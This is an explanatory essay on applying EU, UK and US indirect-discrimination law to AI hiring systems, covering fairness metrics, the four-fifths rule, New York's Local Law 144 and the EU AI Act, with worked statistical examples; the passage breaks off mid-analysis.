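# Can legal tests for indirect discrimination be used to evaluate AI systems?

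## What indirect discrimination is and what an AI evaluation would have to decide

In European Union and United Kingdom law, indirect discrimination is a practice that applies to everyone alike but puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. Protected characteristics are traits, such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The nearest doctrine in the United States is disparate impact. Courts developed both doctrines while judging human institutions, in disputes over pension schemes, dismissal laws and hiring tests. Employers, banks and public bodies now use AI systems to make some of the same decisions, and developers and regulators want to find discrimination in those systems before a claimant has to go to court. The legal tests are an obvious source of criteria, but how far they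 can be used depends on how much of each test a computer can carry out.

Suppose an employer uses a program to screen CVs from a thousand women and a thousand men. The program receives no information about anyone's sex, yet it advances 300 of the men and only 200 of the women to interview.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that had too many applicants in the 1980s and built a program to sort them. The school trained the program on its past admission files. Its selectors had favoured men and people without an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their preferences. The choice of what to predict can have a similar effect. If an employer defines a good employee as one who is rarely late, a program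 will mark down people who live far from the workplace. Where people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and have longer journeys, the program will disadvantage them even if they do the job better in other respects.

A tribunal could not decide from the two totals whether the employer in the example had broken the law. It would ask whether the comparison should include all 2,000 applicants or only those with the right qualifications, and whether the gap arose by chance in one recruitment round. It would also ask the employer what the program selects for, whether the job requires it, and whether the employer could have found equally good candidates in a way that disadvantaged women less.

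### The legal definitions

The law distinguishes this situation from direct discrimination. Under the EU's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), which governs equal treatment of men and women at work, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably on grounds of sex than another in a comparable situation. O'Cinneide, a law professor at University College London, notes that the EU's other equality directives define it in essentially identical terms for their own grounds. Under section 13 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010*, the less favourable treatment must be "because of" the protected characteristic. EU law permits direct discrimination only under an express exception, such as a genuine occupational requirement, and section 13 offers a general defence of justification only for age. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) expect direct discrimination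 cases involving automated systems to be rare. They see a greater risk of indirect discrimination that is widespread and hard to notice.

Under the 2006 directive, indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put one sex at a particular disadvantage compared with the other. The employer has a defence if a legitimate aim objectively justifies the practice and the means are appropriate and necessary. Article 14 applies the ban to selection criteria and recruitment conditions, so it covers the CV program. *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) uses the same definition for goods and services. The words "would put" suggest that a claimant need not wait for the harm to happen, which matters to anyone who evaluates a system before release. But the Court of Justice of the EU has not been consistent on this point, and in some cases has insisted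 on a specific and concrete comparison.

Section 19 of the British Act splits the definition into four conditions. A person (A) who applies a provision, criterion or practice to another (B) discriminates indirectly if:

- A also applies it, or would apply it, to people without B's characteristic;
- people with the characteristic are, or would be, at a particular disadvantage compared with people without it;
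- B personally suffers that disadvantage, or would suffer it;
- A cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The third condition requires the disadvantage to apply to the individual claimant, so a difference between groups is never enough for a claim by itself. If the program rejected a woman because she lacked an essential licence, her claim might fail on this condition even if the program disadvantaged women in general. Since January 2024, section 19A has also protected people who lack the characteristic but suffer substantively the same disadvantage. If the program marks down career breaks, and this disadvantages women, a man who took several years out to care for a parent may also have a claim, which an evaluation that only sorts results by sex would miss.

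In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids, in employment, both disparate treatment, which is intentional, and disparate impact, which can be unintentional. Waxman, Lee and colleagues state the rule on disparate impact in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which concerns a transport authority's cutoff score on an entry-level test. A practice with a disparate impact by sex is unlawful unless the employer demonstrates that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". A CV program that advances only applicants above a certain score uses much the same kind of cutoff.

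The federal government moved against this doctrine in 2026. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, released an opinion calling the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, unconstitutional. The office objected that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent, according to Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Courthouse News, 2026). On the office's reading, an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The commission has come close to dropping its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July the Education Department rescinded its own rule for schools, according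 to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). A case about disparate impact liability is also heading to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

None of these agency steps repeals the statute, but they show that the numbers capture little of the legal doctrine. The CV program advances 300 men and 200 women under either reading of Title VII, but an employer who fails a strict necessity test might easily pass one that requires only convenience.

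### The order of proof

A court considers these questions in stages, and the claimant must first identify a practice. This is harder with software than with a written policy, because the practice could be the whole program, its cutoff score, or the weight it gives to unbroken employment. Wachter and colleagues cite a Hungarian case on public housing in which the court could separate a large system into its policies and examine them one at a time. Complex machine-learning models often cannot be separated like that. The difficulty also matters in the United States, where Knappenberger notes that plaintiffs have had to trace significant statistical disparities to specific policies.

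She must then show the disadvantage, which in Wachter and colleagues' account of EU law means showing that a particular harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with its effect on others in a similar situation. She can use statistics, but courts have also accepted common-sense assessment and inferences from circumstantial evidence. The status of situation testing, in which matched applicants differ only in the protected trait, is contested. European judges have used statistics fairly rarely. When an employer treated part-time workers badly, for example, it was common knowledge that most of them were women. There is no such common knowledge about which phrases in a CV are associated with being a woman, so a case against a CV program will depend much more on statistics.

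If the claimant succeeds, she has a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence of discrimination that the other side must answer it. Article 19 of the 2006 directive requires facts from which discrimination "may be presumed". Under section 136 of the *Equality Act 2010*, the facts must allow the court to find a breach in the absence of any other explanation. The burden then moves to the respondent, who must show that there was no breach, as the Act's official explanatory notes confirm. In Mr Efobi's case, which Local Government Lawyer reported, the UK Supreme Court held that the claimant must first prove her facts on the balance of probabilities. In EU law, a refusal to hand over relevant information can itself contribute to a prima facie case, which gives the owner of an opaque program a reason to explain it.

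The employer can now respond in two ways. It can deny the link between the result and the protected characteristic, for example by showing that women and men with the required licence advanced at the same rate. Or it can accept that the program disadvantages women and justify it. In the EU and the UK, the employer must prove the whole justification, including that the means were necessary, which courts assess through the stages of the proportionality test. US law divides the burden of proof. According to the summary of the US Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employer who proves business necessity can still lose if the plaintiff shows that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves its legitimate needs.

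These rules about burdens determine who loses when evidence is missing. A court must find against an employer that gives no convincing answer to a prima facie case. An AI evaluation usually has no opposing parties and no deadline for an answer. If the vendor of the CV program has never studied whether its scores predict performance at work, the evaluator must either leave the question of justification open or follow the law and count the missing evidence against the vendor. Either choice is defensible, but it affects the result, so the evaluator ought to state it.

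### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes in advance what counts as a breach, as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour does. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves that to be judged in each case. Rules are easy to apply and predict, but they prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct, and people can find ways around them. Judgments under a standard can reflect conditions such as fog or an empty road, but drivers learn exactly what the standard required only afterwards.

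The law on indirect discrimination consists mostly of standards, such as "particular disadvantage", "legitimate aim" and "necessary", which courts must apply case by case. The Court of Justice has described the required disparity in phrases like "considerably more" and "far more", seldom as a percentage, and it has accepted that a smaller gap may be enough if it persists over a long period. The United States has something closer to a fixed threshold in the four-fifths rule, a numerical rule of thumb for comparing selection rates that federal agencies published in 1978. But that comparison is only the first step, and an employer whose practice shows a disparity must still meet the standard of business necessity.

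According to Wachter and colleagues, European law deliberately avoids setting a single threshold for disparity. How serious a disparity is depends on the kind of harm, whether it affects a minority, and whether it continues an older injustice in that country, and a single threshold would treat all these situations alike. They acknowledge that this flexibility has drawbacks. Courts have used contradictory tests, protection varies between member states, and a company that wants to discriminate can choose the fairness metric that makes it look best.

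Software tends to turn flexible legal standards into fixed rules. Once a developer writes a check that passes any system whose gap between groups is below a certain figure, that figure operates as law for everyone the system assesses, although no legislature or court chose it. Wachter and colleagues object to thresholds "frozen" in code because such thresholds move the power to interpret the law from judges to developers.

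### Three meanings of "operationalize"

Proposals to turn discrimination law into tests for AI systems often leave unclear what the tests are for. The tests could serve at least three purposes, which have very different requirements.

An evaluation can measure facts relevant to the legal test. For the CV program, an evaluator can count how many women and men advance, perhaps separately for each type of job, and check whether the scores predict later performance. Even these measurements require the evaluator to decide whom to count. If the program never receives applicants' sex, the evaluator must also collect or infer it.

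An evaluation can also flag a prima facie case by reporting that the employer would have to answer the facts if a claimant presented them. This requires judgment about whom to compare and how large a gap is worrying. Mistakes are usually recoverable. A false alarm means the employer has to investigate, and a cautious evaluator can set a low threshold to miss fewer cases because a person will review whatever is flagged.

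Reaching the verdict is a much larger task. The evaluator would have to weigh the employer's aim, the quality of its evidence and the other methods it could have used, and then declare the program lawful or unlawful. An unlawful program wrongly certified as lawful could stay in use for years. Predicting what a tribunal would decide is also different from deciding the case. An accurate prediction might be very useful to an employer's lawyers, but it does not bind the employer or give a rejected applicant a remedy.

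### The argument that fairness cannot be automated

Wachter and colleagues argue that the verdict is out of a machine's reach. They build their case through a long review of European judgments. Reduced to its steps, it runs as follows:

1. Whether a practice is indirect discrimination turns on contextual choices, including how far the practice reaches, which groups to compare, how much disadvantage is enough and what evidence counts.
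2. These choices cannot be fixed in advance.
3. An automated evaluation needs them fixed in advance.
4. Therefore the legal test cannot be automated.

The case law supports the first premise well. The Court of Justice leaves it to national courts to decide whether statistics are "valid, representative and significant", and they do not all decide the same way.

The second premise conflates two claims. The first is that EU legislators and courts have so far mostly declined to fix the choices. As the authors accept, that could change. New legislation could fix them, and the four-fifths rule shows that public authorities can fix at least one. The second claim is that only courts and regulators, as the authors write, have the democratic legitimacy to settle such questions, and that developers should not do it for them by default. Better technology would not change who has that legitimacy.

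The authors still see a role for computation. They want an "early warning system" that regularly produces standard statistical evidence, and they propose using a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which compares the make-up of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups after allowing for legitimate factors. People notice when a manager promotes only men, but an applicant whose CV is filtered out by a program may never learn that it happened, let alone how other applicants fared. The company running the program is often the only party that could produce the figures. Common evidence would help both claimants and judges, though the authors are explicit that their measure cannot determine whether a disparity is illegal or justified. In the terms used above, they favour automated measurement and a good deal of automated flagging, but leave the verdict to courts.

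The third premise is Wachter and colleagues' cautious claim that scalable automated methods "seemingly require" clear-cut rules or quantifiable thresholds. This was a fair description of the fairness toolkits of the time, which computed a number and compared it with another, but it fits language models less well. An evaluator can give a model the text of section 19, the CV program's results and the employer's explanation, and ask whether the program is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The model will give an answer with reasons without anyone setting a threshold first, though the answer may not be good. Wachter and colleagues also held that AI has no common-sense understanding of equality in context and cannot take in the local political and social factors of a case. Researchers can now test this empirical claim by having models make judgments against open-ended criteria.

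The objection about authority still applies even if a model can apply a criterion that has not been fixed. If the evaluator's instructions leave open whom to compare, the model's training will shape that choice, and no judge or regulator will have had a say in it. In one respect this is worse than a threshold in code, because an employer and a rejected applicant can both read the threshold and argue that it is too high or too low. How a model interprets "proportionate" is not written down anywhere, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer.

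## Particular disadvantage and what group fairness metrics measure

A claimant must first show particular disadvantage, which seems possible to calculate. Computer scientists have devised many formulas, called group fairness metrics, for comparing a system's outcomes or errors across groups. They did not design these formulas to implement the legal test, and different metrics often give opposite results for the same system.

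Suppose the employer runs its CV program on another 2,000 applicants. This time 440 of the 1,000 men and 260 of the 1,000 women advance to interview.

### The main metrics

Demographic parity requires the program to advance the same share of each group. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, write it as:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

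Here Ŷ = 1 means the program advances the applicant, A is the applicant's group, and the vertical bar means "given that". The program advances 44% of men and 26% of women, so it misses parity by 18 percentage points.

The impact ratio presents the same gap as a division. It is one group's selection rate over the rate of the most selected group:

0.26 / 0.44 = 0.59

Women therefore advance at 59% of the men's rate. An evaluator can calculate both figures from the outcomes and the applicants' sex, without knowing who could do the job.

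Equalized odds brings in that missing fact. Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant is really suitable. The program must then advance the same share of suitable applicants in each group, and also the same share of unsuitable ones:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0

The true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants who advance, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants who advance. Equal opportunity, a looser version of equalized odds, compares only the true positive rates between groups.

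Calibration concerns the meaning of a score. If the program gives each applicant a score S between 0 and 1, it is calibrated when a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being suitable for women and men alike:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

A program that only advances or rejects people has no scores to check, so the nearest equivalent is predictive parity, under which applicants who advance are equally likely to be suitable whichever group they belong to. Grazioso and colleagues associate equalized odds with the viewpoint of the person being assessed and predictive parity with that of the decision maker. A suitable applicant cares about the risk of being wrongly rejected, while a recruiter wants to know how much to trust a recommendation.

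### Why the metrics conflict

A group's base rate is the share of its members who are suitable for the job. Suppose 400 of the male applicants and 100 of the female applicants are suitable, and the program makes errors at the same rate for both sexes.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants who advance | 320 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
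| Unsuitable applicants who advance | 120 of 600 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| All who advance | 440 (44%) | 260 (26%) |
| Share of those advancing who are suitable | 73% | 31% |

The program satisfies equalized odds exactly and classifies 80% of each sex correctly, so the employer can truthfully call it equally accurate for both. But a rejected woman can rightly object that it advances women at only 59% of the rate for men (an impact ratio of 0.59). Its recommendations are also far less reliable for women than for men.

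Some simple algebra shows that this is not a quirk of the numbers. If p is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

When TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves:

gap in selection rates = (gap in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. When TPR equals FPR, the program advances unsuitable people at the same rate as suitable ones. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same result and illustrate it with a bank that preselects mortgage applications. In their invented data, a third of experienced workers repay on time but only a tenth of young workers do. At one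 setting, the bank's classifier picks 30% of those who will repay and 30% of those who will not, in both groups. It therefore satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, but it predicts repayment no better than random selection.

Predictive parity runs into the same difficulty. The odds that an advancing applicant is suitable are:

p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

If the error rates match and the base rates differ, these odds must differ too, unless the program never advances an unsuitable person. COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, prompted a dispute of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica looked at people who did not go on to reoffend, and found that the tool had put Black people in the higher-risk categories almost twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS answered that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both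 groups. Grazioso and colleagues explain that both claims can be true when base rates differ.

The conflict would remain even if the program made no errors. It would then advance exactly the 400 suitable men and 100 suitable women, satisfying equalized odds and predictive parity, but its impact ratio would be 0.25, much worse than the flawed program's.

### What European courts look for

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) argues that EU law sets no fixed threshold for disparity, so a developer who asks what score would make a system lawful will mostly be told that it depends.

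The Court of Justice has developed some criteria for statistical evidence, which *Proving discrimination* (Mealha, 2026) collects from its judgments. The difference between groups should be significant, or smaller but persistent, and the figures should not reflect a cyclical, short-term or chance pattern.

In Seymour-Smith (C-167/97, 1999), the Court considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The Court said that these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a lesser disparity could count if it stayed fairly constant over a long period. When the case returned to Britain, the House of Lords found that the disparity had lasted long enough to need justifying, but accepted the government's justification.

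KfH (C-184/22), decided in 2024, concerned part-time carers who received overtime supplements only after working more than full-time hours. Women were the majority among both the part-time and the full-time staff. The Court held that it was enough for the disadvantaged part-time group to contain significantly more women than men, even if the full-time group did not consist mostly of men. The Court again gave no percentage for "significantly".

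By these standards the CV program's gap of 18 percentage points looks serious. The result of a single recruitment round could still be due to chance, but the program also advanced fewer women in the previous round, when the gap was 10 points. Persistence is part of the legal test, and it is easier to measure when software is used. An employer that logs every decision could track the gap for years, whereas the claimants in Seymour-Smith had to rely on national employment statistics.

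A claimant does not need statistics when the disadvantage is obvious. Weerts and colleagues give the example of Kalliri (C-409/16), which concerned a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits. Such a rule clearly excludes far more women than men. An evaluator of an AI system might find a similarly obvious rule in the code or the instructions, such as a penalty for career breaks, and flag it before the system processes any applications.

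The comparisons in these cases resemble demographic parity much more than equalized odds, because the courts looked at how many women and men a rule affected without first sorting them by merit. An employer that presents equal error rates has therefore not shown that there is no disadvantage. Equal error rates are closer to an explanation of the disadvantage, and that explanation works only if the employer's measure of suitability is sound. Grazioso and colleagues make a similar point about metrics that compare only people with the same qualifications or credit history. Treating such a factor as a legitimate reason for unequal results is a normative choice, which they say functions like objective justification. If the factor is itself a proxy for sex or ethnic origin, controlling for it can hide the disparity. The result can also change when the evaluator splits the applicants by job.

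### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

US enforcement agencies use a numerical threshold called the four-fifths rule. They generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a disparity that the employer may have to justify. The CV program's ratios of 0.59 and, in the earlier round, 0.67 are both well below this threshold. The women in Seymour-Smith met the British condition at 89% of the men's rate, so the disparity would generally not have counted as evidence of adverse impact under the US rule.

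The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has come close to dropping. Title VII contains no such figure, and courts can depart from the guidelines. Even under the guidelines, the 80% line is not decisive. A smaller disparity can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

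A significance test estimates how easily chance could have produced the gap. In the CV example, 35% of all applicants advance. If sex made no difference, the gap between two groups of 1,000 would typically vary by:

√(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.021

The actual gap of 0.18 is more than eight times this standard deviation, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the CV program's results. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 case on jury selection, the US Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make chance a suspect explanation. Lower courts have since used this threshold in employment cases.

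The impact ratio and the significance test can lead to different conclusions. If a smaller employer's program advances 22 of 50 men and 13 of 50 women, the ratio is still 0.59, but the gap is only 1.9 standard deviations, so chance remains a possible explanation. If a very large employer's program advances 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, the gap is 2.8 standard deviations, but the ratio is 0.96 and few courts would think the difference important. An evaluator should report both measures, because the ratio measures the size of a disparity and the test measures the strength of the evidence for it.

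Even then, the ratio depends on whether the evaluator compares pass rates or failure rates. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a basic check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, so the disparity looks small. But women fail five times as often as men (10% against 2%).

Researchers also use the 80% figure well outside hiring. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes it as a general convention in fairness research, and notes that the US statute on lending discrimination does not adopt it. Another convention treats a difference in selection rates below 0.1 as broadly acceptable. The two can give opposite results. A program that advances 9% of men and 3% of women meets the 0.1 convention, with a difference of 0.06, but fails the 80% convention, with an impact ratio of 0.33. If an employer interviews few of its applicants, almost any disparity would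 meet the 0.1 convention.

### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

Choosing a metric also involves deciding how to treat existing inequality. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) divides fairness metrics into two classes on this basis. Bias-preserving metrics, such as equalized odds, treat the outcomes recorded in the data as correct and measure how accurately a system reproduces them for each group. A system that reproduces them perfectly always satisfies these metrics, however unequal the outcomes are. Under bias-transforming metrics, such as demographic parity, the recorded outcomes do not justify unequal results.

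The table above assumed that 100 of the women were suitable. In practice the employer would have to estimate that number, perhaps from past managers' ratings. If those managers underrated women, the true number might be 250. A program that matched the ratings perfectly would satisfy equalized odds when measured against them, while rejecting 150 women who could do the job.

Wachter and colleagues hold that EU non-discrimination law aims to change society and "level the playing field" as well as to stop new discrimination. A system that satisfies a bias-preserving metric can carry old inequality into new decisions about individuals. Those decisions can give rise to a prima facie case of indirect discrimination, and whoever chose the metric may then have to justify them. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend bias-transforming metrics.

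This makes bias-preserving metrics legally risky but not unlawful. An employer with good evidence that its measure of suitability predicts performance could still win a case. Grazioso and colleagues observe that statistical parity neither establishes nor excludes discrimination, so using a bias-transforming metric does not remove the legal risk either.

A practical argument against demographic parity is that some differences in base rates are real. If the figures in the table were correct and the program had to advance 350 women and 350 men, at least 250 of those women would be unsuitable. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more common in one sex. Doctors do not want a test to diagnose it equally often in both sexes, and they care much more about whether the errors are similar and the results reliable. Bargh and colleagues conclude more broadly that organisations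 should examine base rates before relying on demographic parity, and they recommend changing legal frameworks that depend on it.

Much therefore depends on whether the recorded base rates can be trusted, and a metric that assumes the records are accurate cannot test this. Adjusting the data does not resolve the question either. Narla cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but data from an audit study still revealed a disparity of about 10%.

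Developers face another difficulty when they try to achieve parity as well as measure it. A common technique is to apply a different cutoff score to each group. If the CV program advanced women who scored above 60 and men who scored above 70, it would be using sex as a basis for the decision. Weerts and colleagues explain that EU law treats this explicit use of a protected characteristic as direct discrimination. A man who scored 65 could therefore claim direct discrimination, even if the developer was trying to remedy indirect discrimination.

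The technique does not always reduce disparities in selection rates as intended. Narla tested it in eight evaluations, covering areas such as criminal justice, lending and education. It reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset that began with a large gap, but increased it in 3 of the 4 that were already close to parity. These numbers are small, and the failures among the 14 reversed once Narla excluded very small groups or set the cutoffs on separate data. The results still give developers reason to check the outcome after any correction.

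The distinction between the two classes is most useful as a warning about data. Anyone who reports equal error rates should say who decided which applicants were suitable, and how. The distinction is less convincing as a general reason to prefer one metric, because an evaluator can report the gap in selection rates as evidence of disadvantage and also use error rates to examine the employer's explanation.

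### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has written a fairness metric into legislation. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

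The city's rules require the auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it would allow the employer in the example to publish its ratio of 0.59 and keep using the program. The law automates measurement and leaves others to decide what the figure means, which is roughly the division of labour that Wachter and colleagues favoured in their earlier paper. Publication is meant to give applicants, journalists and regulators a figure to question.

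Few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for them, searching as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer does not have to publish a report if its tool does not substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring its duties. The researchers call this null compliance. It also weakens any conclusion from the published ratios, because employers with poor results have the most reason to decide that the law does not apply to them. A published ratio of 0.59 could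 help a rejected applicant bring a claim under Title VII.

The city department responsible for enforcing the law had found little non-compliance by the end of 2025. An audit published that December by the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases.

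### The EU AI Act's duty to look for bias

The EU's AI Act instead imposes a duty to look for bias without prescribing a metric. It classes recruitment systems as high-risk, as well as many systems used in credit, education and welfare. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text of the provision on data, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases, including those likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Providers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases.

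Article 10 does not specify a metric or a threshold. To find out which biases matter, a provider has to consult discrimination law, where the criteria in Seymour-Smith and KfH are open-ended. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) developed a monitoring system with a European recruitment platform that has more than 10 million candidates. The platform's staff wanted recommended thresholds for triggering an alert, and advice on how many candidates they needed for a metric to be meaningful.

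These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. One reason stated in the regulation is that technical standards were late.

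The same regulation changed the rules on sensitive data. An evaluator cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and EU data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. It does not place sex or age in this special category, so the employer can count women and men more easily than ethnic minorities. A new Article 4a allows providers to process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The article also covers deployers, such as an employer that buys a CV program. The earlier exception had drawn criticism from He and colleagues because it covered development but not monitoring after release.

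Technical standards will supply much of the detail missing from Article 10. European standards bodies draft them, and the Commission then checks that they reflect the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies following a standard benefit from a presumption of conformity once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The first such reference, for a quality management standard, appeared on 14 October 2026. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment the same month.

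*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) explains that the draft would require a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the protected grounds in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The provider would then choose and justify a metric for each risk, set its error tolerances before testing, and record all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot do well on every metric at once. It would require testing of the data and the system's outputs, but only recommends testing real-world effects.

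Fixing the tolerance in advance prevents a company from running ten metrics and reporting the one that makes its system look best, but the company still picks the metric and the tolerance. The provider of the CV program could choose equalized odds, set a tolerance of five percentage points, and pass with a gap of zero while the program advanced 180 fewer women than men. The draft's published scope, given in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", whereas discrimination law does not depend on whether an employer finds a disparity unwelcome.

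Few outsiders will be able to object to these choices. Napolitano notes that most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, and that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. An applicant would have no right to know in advance which metric the provider had chosen or how large a gap it considered acceptable. New York's law at least aims to make the ratio public. The drafting process has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the standards bodies' work more transparent.

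The presumption of conformity would apply only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still bring a claim under the equality directives. He and colleagues point out that a court may find a system discriminatory even if it appears fair on a particular metric. The employer would therefore still have to justify the 18-point gap, even if it was within the provider's tolerance.

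## Choosing the comparison group

The CV program's 18-point gap comes from comparing all male applicants with all female applicants. The employer may object that this is the wrong comparison, because applicants for different jobs were not competing for the same places. If a court agrees, the gap can shrink or disappear before the employer has to justify anything.

Courts make two kinds of comparison in discrimination cases. In a claim of indirect discrimination, a court compares groups within a pool, the people affected by the challenged practice. If the claim concerns sex, for example, the court compares the proportion of women in the pool who are disadvantaged with the proportion of men. In a claim of direct discrimination, it usually compares the claimant with a comparator, a real or hypothetical person in a comparable situation who lacks the protected characteristic. For both kinds of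 claim, section 23 of the British Equality Act requires that there be "no material difference" between the circumstances of the cases compared, but it gives no general list of material differences.

### Who belongs in the pool

Wachter and colleagues start from Allonby (C-256/01, 2004), in which the Court of Justice held that the challenged rule determines who belongs in the comparison. A national law can affect everyone in the country, while a company's pay policy affects only its staff. It is less clear whom an online system affects. If Amazon advertises a job, a claimant could argue for using statistics on the whole world, on the people who applied, or on the applicants who met the minimum requirements.

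The same argument could decide the case against the CV program. Among the 500 applicants whom the employer considers suitable, 80% of each sex advance, so the gap disappears if the employer persuades the court to count only them. The claimant will reply that she is also challenging the employer's idea of suitability. She might even want a larger pool if the employer showed its advertisement mostly to men.

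Claimants have lost cases over the choice of comparison group. In Maniero (C-457/17, 2018), a German foundation offered scholarships only to people who had passed the country's first state law examination. A man with a law degree from outside the EU complained of discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. The Court compared everyone who had passed the examination with everyone who had not, and found no evidence that the requirement affected one ethnic group more than others. In Jyske Finans (C-668/15, 2017), a Danish lender asked some car loan applicants for extra identification because of their country of birth. The claimant compared people of Danish ethnicity with everyone else. The Court rejected this comparison as too abstract, since a country of birth does not establish anyone's ethnic group.

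Sweden's Labour Court was less strict about the comparison group in a case about a language requirement. It accepted, without comparing particular ethnic groups, that the requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish. It then found the requirement justified.

Choosing a comparison group is also difficult when someone belongs to two protected groups. In Parris (C-443/15, 2016), a pension scheme paid a surviving partner only if the couple had formed a civil partnership before the member turned 60. Mr Parris could not meet this condition because civil partnerships were not yet legal when he reached that age. The Court considered age and sexual orientation separately, and held that a rule that does not discriminate on either ground alone cannot discriminate through their combined effect. Similarly, an evaluation that reports results for women and for ethnic minorities, but not for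 ethnic minority women, can miss a disadvantage specific to that group.

### The CV program's results by job

The employer was recruiting for two jobs, and most of the men applied for one while most of the women applied for the other.

| | Men who advance | Women who advance |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Administration | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
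| Both jobs | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |

Women and men do equally well within each job. The overall gap arises because the program rejects a larger share of applicants for administration, where most of the women applied. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the totals disappears or reverses when the totals are broken down.

The measure that Wachter and colleagues propose as standard evidence, conditional demographic disparity, deals with this situation. Demographic disparity exists when a group makes up a larger share of the people a practice disadvantages than of the people it favours. For the program as a whole:

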